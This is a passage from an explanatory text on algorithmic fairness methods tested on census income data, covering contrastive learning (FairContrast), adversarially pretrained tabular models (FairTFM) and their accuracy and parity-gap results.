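| $50,000 | 30% | 11% | 19 points | 0.37 | 76% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 0.21 | 94% |

Incomes are the same in every row. As the threshold rises, the difference shrinks but the ratio gets worse, so demographic parity appears to improve by one common measure and worsen by the other. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates under parity also falls, from 28 points at the lowest threshold to 6 at the highest.

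Ding and colleagues created a newer income task from 2018 census data, keeping the $50,000 threshold although prices had risen by about 70% since 1994. In the version that Han and colleagues used, 41% of people had high incomes. Their ordinary network had a parity gap between men and women of 9.1 points, compared with 16.7 on Adult, and an equal opportunity gap of 1.8 points, compared with 7.9. It was 82.3% accurate, 23 points better than predicting a low income for everyone. On Adult, the advantage was only ten points, so losing one point of accuracy removes a much larger share of it than on the 2018 data.

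The newer datasets cover every state and several years. Ding and colleagues found that gaps for the same task vary considerably between states, and that a model trained in one state or year may differ in accuracy and gap when used in another. Adult is a single national sample from 1994, so it cannot show whether one method's advantage over another holds across places and times.

### Contrastive learning

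Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar representations to chosen pairs of examples and different representations to others. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) chooses the pairs to hide sex without an adversary. It pairs each high-earning man with a random high-earning woman, and everyone else with someone of the same sex and income level.

In the version that forms pairs without treating other people of the same income level as matches, the loss for person i with partner j is

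−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two representations, τ is a fixed setting and the sum covers the partner and the other people in the batch. Suppose τ = 1, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and two other people have similarities of 0.1 and −0.3. The loss is 0.56. If the partner's similarity fell to 0.1, the loss would rise to 0.98, so training pulls high-earning men towards high-earning women. The supervised version pulls together everyone with the same income level. Both versions add this loss to the usual loss for predicting income.

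Tayebi and colleagues trained each method five times on Adult and reported the average accuracy and the largest parity gap:

| Method | Accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.5% | 18.6 points |
| Adversarial forgetting | 84.1% | 16.4 points |
| FairContrast, unsupervised pairs | 84.4% | 12.0 points |
| FairContrast, supervised | 84.4% | 2.6 points |

Adversarial forgetting, which learns to mask parts of the representation, was the only adversarial method in the comparison. It hardly reduced the gap, but one result for one method is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Zhao and Gordon's adversary came much closer to parity, and the difference is too large for data splits to explain.

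The result for supervised FairContrast is surprisingly good. Zeng and colleagues had to lower accuracy to 83.2% to bring the parity gap close to zero, even with a separate cut-off for each sex. The pairing also makes high-earning men and women look alike, which promotes equal opportunity rather than parity. At this accuracy, even full equalized odds would leave a parity gap of around ten points. Something else, such as many more false positives among women, would have to close the rest of the gap, and that would normally lower accuracy.

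The theory in the paper does not resolve this. According to a theorem by Tayebi and colleagues, their loss penalises information about sex beyond what income reveals, but in their derivation the term has the opposite sign, so the loss rewards such information. Pairing more people across the sexes weakens the reward but does not turn it into a penalty.

### Pretrained models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained to make predictions on many different tables. The user supplies labelled rows from a new table as context, and the model predicts the labels of other rows without further training. Adversarial training would remove this convenience because it is normally done separately for each new task.

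In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) moved the adversary into pretraining. They generated 300,000 artificial tables and randomly chose one column of each as the protected attribute. Their model, FairTFM, learned to predict the labels while a second output, behind a gradient reversal layer, tried to predict the chosen column. A user later marks a column such as sex as protected in the context rows, but the model does not need this column for the people whose incomes it predicts.

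The model was tested on 120 tasks from newer census data and 12 other tasks, including Adult with sex, race and age as protected attributes. The results are averages, so they do not show how the model performed on Adult alone.

| Method | Accuracy, 120 census tasks | Parity gap, 120 census tasks | Accuracy, 12 other tasks | Parity gap, 12 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a leading foundation model | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 79.3% | 9.7 points |
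| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 78.0% | 10.0 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 75.2% | 4.9 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 70.8% | 1.1 points |

Some of the accuracy that FairTFM loses relative to TabPFNv2.5 is due to its much smaller network rather than the adversary. On ten tasks, FairTFM at λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as a network of the same design without an adversary, and its gaps were consistently smaller.

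Kenfack and colleagues compared FairTFM mainly with exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly retrains a model on reweighted data and picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. With XGBoost on the 12 other tasks, it reduced the parity gap from 10.0 to 6.2 points while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. FairTFM reached smaller gaps but lost more accuracy. It ranked people much better, with an AUC of 0.80 at λ = 0.7, compared with 0.70 for exponentiated gradient. The study did not compare FairTFM with LAFTR, with Zhang and colleagues' method, or with any other adversary trained for a specific task.

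In the test of exponentiated gradient, the setting for the permitted gap probably did not control the constraint as intended. The researchers varied it from 0.01 to 0.9. A limit of 0.9 should hardly constrain the model, yet the average parity gap was 6.6 points, almost the same as the 6.8 points at a limit of 0.01. A better-tuned version might therefore have reached smaller gaps.

Kenfack and colleagues also tested FairTFM as an encoder on income data from Alabama. They trained XGBoost on its representations, on the original features, and on the output of two methods that do not use an adversary. These were the clustering method of Zemel and colleagues and Correlation Remover, which subtracts from each feature the part that can be predicted linearly from the protected attribute. With sex as the protected attribute, FairTFM's trade-off was competitive with that of the original features and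 better than that of the clustering method. Correlation Remover made XGBoost much less fair.

A likely reason is that Correlation Remover shifts the features of men and women by different amounts. If it subtracts 2.4 from men's weekly hours and adds 3.1 to women's, whole numbers become decimals ending in .6 for men and .1 for women. The averages now match, but a decision tree can still tell men from women by the decimals. A linear model cannot do this, which is consistent with Correlation Remover working best with logistic regression.

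Kenfack and colleagues measured leakage by training XGBoost to predict the protected attribute. Averaged over sex, race and age, its AUC was 0.78 from the original features, 0.75 from the representations of the network without an adversary and 0.54 from FairTFM's at λ = 25, close to the 0.50 of random guessing. At λ = 0.7, the AUC for predicting income was 0.81 from the representations, compared with 0.83 from the original features. FairTFM therefore removed much of the information about the group while preserving information that predicts income. But its adversary does not receive the income label, so it trains the model to hide the group overall, although Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that hides the group within each income level.
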